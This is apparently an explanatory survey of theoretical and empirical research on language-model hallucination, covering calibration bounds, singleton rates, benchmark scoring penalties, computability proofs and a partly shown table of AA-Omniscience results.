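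When models failed to recall a fact, they usually gave a false answer. Fewer than 5% of all responses were abstentions, partial answers or replies that the graders couldn't assess. However, the instructions to give only a short answer probably discouraged models from saying that they didn't know.

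## The statistical argument that trained models must guess wrongly

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) attributes part of models' guessing to the statistics of pretraining. It proves that a model that predicts text well must generate false statements at some minimum rate, even if every sentence it learned from was true. This minimum depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data, not on the number of parameters, so enlarging a model without adding data doesn't lower it.

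### Facts that follow no pattern

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence saying that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model that hasn't seen this sentence can't distinguish it from many similar sentences that are false. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published, 1977, which no rule determines.

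Systematic facts follow from rules. A model that has learned how numbers work can correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523 without ever having seen the two compared. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for errors on such facts. Many real facts fall in between. If someone eats the same lunch at the same place every day, a model could learn the habit and correctly state what and where they ate on a day it had never read about.

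### Estimating what the training data left out

In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, that can estimate the share of facts missing from a training set using the facts that are present.

Suppose a training set contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are about people whose birthdays are stated only once. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining statements don't include that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so there is also about a 20% chance that it gives a person's birthday that isn't in the training set. This estimate is very accurate for large training sets.

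The 20% is the singleton rate, which is a share of statements and can differ greatly from the share of people who appear only once. If the other 800,000 statements concern 40,000 famous people with 20 mentions each, five-sixths of the people in the set appear only once. Singletons matter because they indicate how much is missing from the training data. A model doesn't necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong, since it may reproduce a fact that appeared only once in training.

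### The bound for a calibrated model

Calibration in this proof is a property of everything a model writes. If a model is calibrated, the statements it generates with roughly the same probability appear in real text with that probability on average. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain.

In the example, about 20% of new birthday statements in real text concern birthdays missing from the training set. Roughly 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must therefore also be absent from the training set. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be wrong.

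Kalai and Vempala's bound holds with probability of at least 1 − ε:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3R/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε)/n)

R is the ratio of true statements to false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one fact, and that all of these facts are true. It also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which rules out inference from one fact to another.

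The last term is negligible for large training sets, but the term with R can be large. At 99% confidence it equals 300R. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which more than cancels the 20%. The original bound therefore gives no information about birthdays at that confidence level. It works better for lunches or invented citations, where false possibilities outnumber true ones by far more.

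### From writing statements to judging them

Vempala and three OpenAI researchers, Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, later developed a more general argument. They released it as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They compare generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid, which is in one sense easier.

Their judging test is an even mixture of valid statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen errors. Any language model can take it, because a model assigns a probability to every statement. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

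error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

Suppose that 100 people appear equally often in the source and a model has learned 80 of their birthdays. For the other 20 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. The model accepts the 80 statements it has learned and rejects all others, including 20 true ones. It therefore misjudges a fifth of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test. Since |V|/|E| is about 0.3% and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 2 × 10% − 0.3% = 19.7%. If the model generates birthday statements itself, 19.9% of them will be false.

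The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If a model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so each such misjudgement adds at least twice its share of the test to the rate of generated errors. If a model rejects true statements, it assigns low probability to part of real text. A calibrated model generates improbable statements about as often as they occur in real text, but nearly all the improbable statements available to it are false, so these misjudgements also lead to generated errors.

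The theorem requires a finite set of plausible statements, a clear line between valid ones and errors, and training data without errors. Errors must also greatly outnumber valid statements, so true-or-false questions need a separate theorem. The version that includes prompts assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but expect even more errors when it does not hold. The results do not depend on the network's design or on predicting one word at a time.

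Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it accepts, multiplying all those probabilities by one constant would reduce its loss, and training would normally make that adjustment.

### The birthday example with numbers

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derived a new version of the singleton bound, which holds with 99% probability:

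error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, 2/W is only 0.5 percentage points. The table applies the formula to a perfectly calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20%.

| Birthday statements in training data | Correction for sample size | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
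| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated program with an error rate almost as low as this, so the minimum can't be much higher. With 100 million statements, the program's error rate would be at most 20.1%. The 20% singleton rate is only an illustration, and anyone using the bound for a forecast would have to measure the rate in a real training set.

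Country capitals all appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate. Academic works also usually appear in several places, such as CVs, publishers' pages and other bibliographies, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for models to invent references. They suggest limited model capacity as a cause, which fits Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models produced better references.

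The comparison with judging also covers errors caused by a poor model. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, chooses each word based on the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because "she" is too far back. On an even mixture of sentences about men and women, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A model that uses the whole sentence avoids the problem, so better or larger models can remove this kind of error.

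### A limit on base models

The bound applies to base models, which have been through pretraining only. A heading in the OpenAI preprint reads "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers only from a database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. The bound doesn't force this program to make errors because the program is badly miscalibrated, since real text contains far more than its few answers.

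Adding "I don't know" replies to the pretraining data isn't enough to stop a base model from guessing wrongly. Kalai and colleagues' bound holds however many such replies the data contains. The replies show how often other writers declined to answer a question, but not which facts this particular model failed to learn. Developers can address that in post-training, when they can find out what the model gets wrong.

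### Experiments on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship using training data they could control. The study appeared in *PNAS* in 2026, reviewed by Kalai and Vempala. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how many of the records were repeats. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

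The error rate rose only half as fast as the singleton rate, which is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns tested only the direction of each effect, not the bound itself, because they found that the exact relationship varied too much between models and datasets.

They also miscalibrated models on purpose. They fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, on invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%, and repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. The rate of false statements in the model's free writing fell by about 40%, but its error rate on direct questions barely changed. The repetition presumably made the model write more about people it already described correctly, without teaching it much about anyone else. A user who asks for a particular person's birthday would gain little.

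The timing of the repetition also mattered. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples near the end of training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. All of these models are very small by current standards.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Using Kalai and Vempala's framework, they proved that a model that innovates, meaning it produces statements that weren't in its training data, will hallucinate with high probability whether or not it is calibrated. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it makes a model innovate less, as repeating examples probably did for Miao and Kearns. The proof keeps the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it doesn't apply to a model that correctly works out a new sum.

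### More data and more rare facts

Collecting more text from the same source repeats some facts that had appeared only once, which should lower the singleton rate, but it also adds facts that had not appeared before. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, give a formula for data in which an item's frequency follows a power law. If the item ranked i-th in popularity has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the singleton rate after m samples is proportional to

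m^(1/α − 1)

A larger α means rare items make up less of the data. Cao and colleagues measured word frequencies and found an α of 1.5 in solutions to programming problems, 1.11 in stories and 0.92 in Wikipedia articles. The table shows what the formula implies for several values of α.

| α | Reduction in singleton rate per tenfold data | Data needed to cut the rate from 20% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (program code) | 54% | 1,000 times as much |
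| 1.25 | 37% | 100,000 times as much |
| 1.11 (stories) | about 20% | billions of times as much |
| 1.0 | none | no amount is enough |

Wikipedia's α of 0.92 is outside the range where the formula makes sense, but it also suggests little or no improvement. If these values hold for facts, more data will barely reduce base models' minimum error rate on arbitrary facts.

That condition may well not hold, because Cao and colleagues counted words and extended the idea to concepts only by analogy. The formula also assumes an endless supply of new items. In their simulations, the singleton rate stayed close to the formula until the number of samples reached about a third of the number of distinct items. The number of birthdays is finite, so a source that kept publishing them would eventually run out of new ones. But many facts never appear in print, and more text can't help with those.

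Developers affect the singleton rate too. They often remove duplicate documents before training, which can turn repeated facts into singletons. They may also add sources full of obscure facts, which could raise the singleton rate without making the model any worse at the questions people already asked.

One of Kalai and Vempala's weaker bounds disappears when the training set is large enough, which left open the possibility that more data alone could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava derived bounds that don't disappear as the training set grows, but their result applies only to models that still innovate, and it doesn't predict how much a model trained on far more data would innovate.

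### What post-training does to calibration

A model's error rate can fall below the singleton rate only if the model is miscalibrated, because the bound subtracts miscalibration. But miscalibration doesn't guarantee fewer errors. A model that gave the same date for everyone would be badly miscalibrated and almost always wrong.

There is good evidence that base models are well calibrated on short answers and that some kinds of post-training change this. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found good calibration in base models of every size, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. It also compared three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model. The base version and one fine-tuned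 on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but one also trained on preferences between answers was not.

Calibration on short answers doesn't always carry over to longer text. The same paper found that base models became miscalibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned before answering. Cao and colleagues used a different measure, comparing how uncertain a model is about its own text with how well it predicts human text. In base models, the gap grew as the text got longer, and models with 70 billion parameters did little better than small ones.

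Kalai and Vempala saw GPT-4's loss of calibration as a trade-off for reducing hallucination. In a December 2025 talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala described a more harmful effect, in which post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer and so encourages confident guesses. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards tends to worsen calibration and increase hallucination. *I-CALM* (2026) adds that training on human feedback can make a model's language more overconfident.

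Protecting privacy can cause similar problems. Differentially private training limits how much a model can learn from any single example. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), this training makes models miscalibrated and increases hallucination.

These findings are compatible because the effect of post-training on errors depends on where it moves probability. It reduces errors if probability moves from guesses to well-learned facts or to "I don't know", and increases them if probability moves to a single confident guess. A calibration score alone can't distinguish these cases. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always reports 0% confidence gets a perfect score if it is always wrong and the worst possible score if it is always right.

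### Why grading rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues also argue that models still guess after post-training because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right, so developers who choose training methods by test scores will tend to select models that guess.

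"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential tests from popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" reply that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

The incentive to guess is real, but the review doesn't show how much of models' guessing it causes. GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half of the SimpleQA questions, even though most leaderboards gave no credit for abstaining at the time. Developers can evidently train a model to abstain before the leaderboards change, if they accept a slightly lower accuracy score.

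### Deriving a penalty for wrong answers

A penalty can make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer when q is above t and abstain when it is below.

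For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The OpenAI preprint gives 2 by mistake, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 90% likely to be right gains an average of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points by answering. At 75% it gains nothing on average, and at 60% it loses an average of 0.6 points. Under ordinary grading, the 60% guess would gain an average of 0.6 points.

Exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to existing mainstream tests and stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. A single model can then adapt to the stated penalty and do well whether it is harsh or mild. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best when it is harsh and a bold model does best when it is mild.

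They acknowledge the drawback that users rarely say how confident an answer needs to be. A model that abstains sensibly when told the penalty might still guess in ordinary conversation. Grading answers only as right, wrong or abstaining also gives no credit for a hedged answer such as "I would guess".

### Stated penalties in practice

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA using open rubrics. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table gives average scores per question.

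| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | 1-point penalty, not stated | 1-point penalty, stated | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty, it improved every score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, but when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models still had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still overestimated their chances of being right.

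Training models to follow a stated threshold has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt had no effect. The training method generates several answers to the same question, compares their rewards, and divides the differences by the spread of rewards within the group. If a group contains only correct and wrong answers, the result is the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. The model therefore received almost no information about the size of the penalty.

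He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest rewards and penalties as training went on, so that they wouldn't dominate it. They then trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. When they raised the stated target from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This was still well short of the 90% target, but the model had become more reliable without getting larger.

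## Proofs that no model can avoid every error

The statistical bound applies only to base models. Other researchers have claimed a stronger result, that no language model of any design can avoid hallucination. The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). It assumes nothing about calibration, rare facts or the quality of the training data, but it implies much less about error rates than the paper's title suggests.

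### A truth function that contradicts every model

Defining truth in the real world is difficult, so Xu and colleagues work in a formal one. Every question is a finite string of characters, and a truth function *f* gives exactly one correct answer to each. The training data can include any number of questions, each with its correct answer. A language model is any program that always finishes and returns an answer. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one of the infinitely many questions differently from *f*.

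The proof takes a list of models and builds a truth function that contradicts each of them in turn. The list can be infinite, as long as a program can write it out. Each model appears on it once for every stage of its training. The table shows the start of such a list, with made-up numbers as answers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | **9** | 6 |
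| Model C | 5 | 7 | **2** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 10 | 3 |

Each correct answer is the bold number on the diagonal plus 1, so model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3, even though model C is right on question 1. A fourth model that answered 5, 10 and 3 would be right on the first three questions, but it would have its own row, and the correct answer to question 4 would be 1 more than its answer. This method, called diagonalization, goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor, who used it to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

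A small change to the construction gives every model infinitely many errors. The correct answer to question n must now differ from the answers that the first n models give to it. The answer to question 2 can't be 7 or 9, and the answer to question 3 can't be 1, 6 or 2. Model A is then wrong on every question, model B on every question from the second onwards, and model C from the third onwards.

Xu and colleagues argue that all existing language models fit on one such list, because the models' computing time grows polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). They also apply the proof to any single model by treating it as a list with one entry and building a truth function for that model alone.

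The proof's weak point is that its truth function depends on the models. That function is computable, so some program that isn't on the list answers every question in that world correctly. By this theorem, even a pocket calculator hallucinates, because 2 + 2 is 5 under some possible truth function. The proof shows that no single training procedure succeeds in every conceivable world, but not that a given model must fail in ours.

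To connect the formal world with the real one, Xu and colleagues list tasks that exceed models' computing power. One is to write out every string of *n* characters using a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 100 there are more than 10^30 strings, so no model could finish, however much text it was trained on. But a model can reply that the task is too long. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. Recalling a birthday is one such problem. They expect larger models and more data can reduce these hallucinations and possibly eliminate them.

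### How the proof treats "I don't know"

Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination unless *f* gives the same reply. Xu and colleagues are more lenient when they discuss the result, accepting that a model that never answers never hallucinates and that a model may decline any number of questions before answering one. But once it answers a question that wasn't in its training data, the diagonal construction can make that answer wrong. If model B declined question 2, the proof would use the next new question it did answer. The calculator has the same problem, because it answers sums it has never seen, and in some possible world those answers are wrong.

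Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that "I don't know" shouldn't simply count as a wrong answer and that many questions can be answered correctly in more than one wording. Xu also points out that real prompts and replies have limited length, so the number of possible questions is finite and a model can't get infinitely many of them wrong. Developers could in principle put every question in the training set, but this is impossible in practice because 26 letters and a space can form more than 10^28 strings of just 20 characters.

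### Questions that no program can always answer

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) uses questions that already have definite answers, so its argument doesn't require an invented truth function. Its main example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for all programs.

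No language model can solve the halting problem, which is to predict correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. For any model, someone could write a program that gives its own code to the model, reads the prediction and does the opposite. The program runs forever if the model predicts that it will stop, and stops if the model predicts that it will run forever, so the model is wrong either way. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses the halting problem in a similar way and concludes that models must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs.

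The calculator objection doesn't apply here, because programs that stop or run forever exist in our world. But the argument works only if the model has to choose one of the two answers, because a model that replies "I can't tell" has made no false statement.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines how much of the result still holds when a system may abstain. In a standard formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, whatever it does with the rest. Such a program, if it never errs, must therefore abstain on infinitely many statements that have a proof or disproof. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add the missing answers by hand.

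This obstacle doesn't exist in simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can in principle determine whether any statement is true. Imamura emphasizes that the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate. The theorem limits how many questions an error-free system can answer, but few people ask a chatbot such questions.

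### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

The diagonal proof shows that a model makes infinitely many errors, but these may still be rare in use, because people don't ask all questions equally often. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the proof, but the infinite number of errors doesn't support its conclusion that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

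Suppose that users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. In the second version of the diagonal proof, the 21st model on the list is wrong on every question after the first 20, but it may be right on the first 20. There are infinitely many later questions, but together they make up only about one in a million of the questions users ask, so the model's error rate could be as low as about 0.0001%.

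Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable method can make the probability of error arbitrarily small. The result holds for every truth function, including those no program can compute, and doesn't contradict the diagonal proof. They compare the remaining errors to those in data compression, where engineers accept codes that fail on a large but very improbable set of messages.

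Their theorem assumes that the training questions are independent random samples from the same distribution as users' questions. It also assumes that every question has at least one acceptable answer, which may be a statement that the problem has no solution, and that every answer in the training data is acceptable. The training set must also be large enough. To know the required size in advance, developers need some information about how often long questions occur.

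The proof uses a simple program that memorizes every question and answer in the training data and returns an empty reply to everything else. As the training data grow, they include nearly all the questions that people ask with any regularity. Suzuki and colleagues count an empty reply as a hallucination unless it is acceptable, so the error rate in their proof falls only because the program leaves fewer questions blank. The program never states a falsehood, however little data it has. For confident errors, the theorem therefore shows that a program can avoid them completely and still answer almost every question. Like Kalai and colleagues' database program, it is not subject to the calibration bound.

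The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no method avoids this in the worst case. If the training set is too small, every method has an average error rate of at least 50% on some combination of truth function and question distribution. They don't conclude that real models need so much data, since real language has patterns that a model can exploit. But those patterns don't help with birthdays and other arbitrary facts.

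Real use meets these conditions only partly:

- **Distribution of questions.** Developers train models mostly on text that people wrote for other purposes. A fact that users often ask about may be rare in that text, and users also ask about events that happened after training.
- **Correct answers.** The web contains false statements. Suzuki and colleagues say that their result essentially survives if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable, but a common misconception breaks even this weaker condition.
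- **Quantity.** The Good–Turing method from the previous section also applies to a sample of users' questions. If 20% of the questions in the sample appear only once, about 20% of new questions will be missing from it, and the memorizing program will leave them blank.

The program also needs unlimited memory. With limited memory, it can make the confident errors that *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* predicts, even with perfect data.

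Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the limit established by the diagonal proof. Their argument supports this, but such a cause can still be impossible to remove, for instance when a fact is missing from the data because it was never written down.

### Valid statements and the range of what a model can say

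A model can also avoid falsehoods by keeping to a narrow set of safe statements. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study this possibility in *Language Generation in the Limit*, using a game between an opponent and a generator. Both know an infinite list of possible "languages", each an infinite set of valid strings. One language might contain all the true statements in one possible world.

The opponent secretly picks a language and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, eventually revealing every one. After each string, the generator must produce one that the opponent hasn't revealed. It gets no feedback on whether its string is in the language. The generator succeeds if, after finitely many mistakes, it produces only strings in the language.

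Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that it is often impossible to work out which language the opponent picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating valid strings is still possible for every such list.

Sets of whole numbers show how both can be true. Suppose the candidates are all the numbers from 0 upwards, those from −1 upwards, those from −2 upwards, and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers, positive and negative. If the lowest number shown so far is −5, the generator can safely produce 50, which belongs to every candidate. It can't tell whether −6 is valid, because the opponent may have picked the set that starts at −5 or may not have reached −6 yet. A model trained only on true statements is in a similar position, since a statement missing from its data may be false or may never have been written down.

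A generator that stays above the lowest number revealed never makes a mistake. But if the opponent picked the set of all whole numbers, there are always infinitely many valid numbers it can't produce. It lacks what Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) call breadth, which is the ability, after enough examples, to produce every valid string it hasn't seen. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, they proved that for any list on which the opponent's language can't be identified, no generator in a broad class can have breadth and also avoid invalid strings. The class includes every model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, even if it can use other software. Later work extended the result to all generators.

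In the example, a generator with breadth would have to include numbers lower than any it had seen, in case the opponent had picked the set of all whole numbers. But those numbers would be invalid if the opponent had picked the set that starts at the lowest number revealed.

Examples of invalid strings remove the conflict between breadth and avoiding errors. If the opponent eventually labels every string as valid or invalid, a generator can achieve both for every such list. In the example, the labels for −5 (valid) and −6 (invalid) identify the set exactly. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for post-training, in which people can label a model's wrong statements.

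The loss of breadth may also be smaller than the theorem suggests. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method can end up covering a vanishing share of the valid strings. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) examines whether every error-free method must do so, and the answer is no. As *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains, every list allows a generator that eventually stops making errors and still covers at least half of the valid strings, measured along a fixed ranking. No generator can guarantee more than half, even if it knows the language, because the opponent can reveal the other half first.

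The one-half result is consistent with that of Kalavasis and colleagues because it counts everything a generator produces over an endless game, while they consider what it can produce at one moment. If the opponent reveals −1,000, the generator can then produce any numbers above it that are still missing.

Coverage that averages one-half can still have large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, measure coverage within every sufficiently large region instead of across the whole ranking. The best guarantee by this measure is zero for some lists, because any generator that eventually stops making errors may leave larger and larger regions almost empty. A chatbot with the same problem would cover most subjects well but say almost nothing about others.

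When a user asks a question, the model can't switch to a safer subject, so giving up breadth roughly means abstaining. These theorems therefore describe a trade-off between false answers and missing ones, without giving a rate for either. Even a generator that eventually stops making mistakes may take arbitrarily long to do so, and could get every question on a particular test wrong.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) do derive minimum error rates in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. They allow a generator to keep making mistakes forever and ask what share of its outputs must be wrong in the long run. The share can be zero if the possible languages fit on a list, even an infinite one. But for any chosen rate, such as 5%, they construct an uncountable collection of languages, one too large for any such list, on which a generator can reach that rate but can't do better. None of these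 minimum rates applies if computer programs can describe every possible language, because the languages then fit on a list.

### A changing world

The proofs so far assume that the truth stays fixed. Bowen Xu's main argument concerns an "open world", in which the future may not resemble the past and nobody knows in advance which tasks a system will face. In such a world, finite experience can't guarantee correct answers, however much computing power the system has. This is David Hume's objection to relying on past experience. In Bertrand Russell's version, a turkey that gets food at the same time every day concludes that it always will, but one day someone slaughters it.

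Bowen Xu divides hallucinations into two kinds. In false memorization, a model contradicts a fact in its training data, an error developers can in principle correct. In false generalization, it wrongly extends a pattern to a new case, and no amount of past data can rule this out. Xu classes errors about facts that have changed since training as outdated knowledge, not hallucination. But a model that names a former office-holder as the current one without expressing doubt is still making a confident factual error.

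Bowen Xu argues that abstention isn't a complete solution, because a system that declined to answer any question outside its records would be little more than a database. It couldn't use the rule *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* to work out 1 × 2. Training a second model to catch errors has a similar limitation, since that model must also judge cases it has never seen.

This shows that no model can guarantee correct answers to every future question, but a model without that guarantee may still make very few errors. Bowen Xu accepts that more data and careful training can make hallucinations rare or negligible in restricted domains. In other domains, the error rate depends partly on how quickly facts change and how often people ask about them. If 1% of questions concern something that has changed since training, and the model always gives the old answer, its error rate will be at least 1%. More text from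 before the change won't reduce that rate, but newer data or a web search could.

### Implications for measured error rates

Every test has a finite number of questions, and a program that stores the right answers will answer them all correctly, so no proof about computability can set a minimum error rate on a particular test. A very small error rate would also be hard to detect. A model that erred once in a million questions would have a 99.6% chance of answering 4,326 randomly chosen questions, the number in SimpleQA, without a mistake.

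| Result | Implication for a measured error rate |
|---|---|
| Diagonal proof | No model has a rate of exactly zero on all questions in all possible worlds |
| Halting problem, without abstention | The rate can't be exactly zero on all questions about programs |
| Undecidable questions, with abstention | The rate can be zero, but only if the model leaves some answerable questions unanswered |
| Suzuki and colleagues' theorem | The rate can be as low as desired with enough ideal data |
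| Validity and breadth | There is a trade-off between false statements and missing ones, with no number attached |
| Panigrahi and colleagues' theorem | The minimum is a positive number, but only for some uncountable collections |
| Open-world argument | No model can guarantee a rate of zero on future questions, and the actual rate has to be measured |

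## Successive language models on questions answered from memory

The theorems do not determine actual error rates, so these have to be measured. The most direct way to see whether they are falling is to give successive models the same questions. Jackson and colleagues have done this since November 2025 with AA-Omniscience, a test run by their company, Artificial Analysis, which evaluates language models from many developers. Over the first year, the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, but the error rate changed much less regularly. In autumn 2026, the most accurate model was still wrong on about 22% of questions, while a less accurate model was wrong on about 5%.

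### How the test works

The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The tested models answer without a search tool or documents. Jackson and colleagues argue that memory matters even for models that can search, because a model relies on it to choose what to search for. If a programmer asks about "MCP", for example, the model should look up the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, rather than "Multi Client Persistence".

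An automatic grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis publishes each model's accuracy, its conditional hallucination rate (which Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate") and a net score from −100 to 100. The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and ignores the rest. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, so a model can get the best score available to it and still state many falsehoods.

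The overall error rate isn't among the three, but any two of them determine it:

overall error rate = accuracy − net score

overall error rate = conditional rate × (100% − accuracy)

Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led the first ranking with a net score of 4.8, an accuracy of 36% and a conditional rate of 48%. The first formula gives 36 − 4.8 = 31.2% and the second gives 48% × 64% = 30.7%. The difference comes from rounding.

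When only the net score and the conditional rate are available, accuracy is (net + conditional) / (1 + conditional), with both written as fractions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a conditional rate of 11%, so its accuracy was 0.65 / 1.11, or 58.6%, and its overall error rate was 58.6 − 54 = 4.6%.

### A year of results

The table shows results for some of the leading models. The data come from the company's successive result pages, from announcements such as Artificial Analysis's (2026) for Claude Fable 5, and from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The words in brackets are settings for how long a model reasons before answering. The last column and the figures marked ≈ are calculated.

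| Date | Model | Net score | Accuracy | Conditional rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 53% | 88% | 41% |
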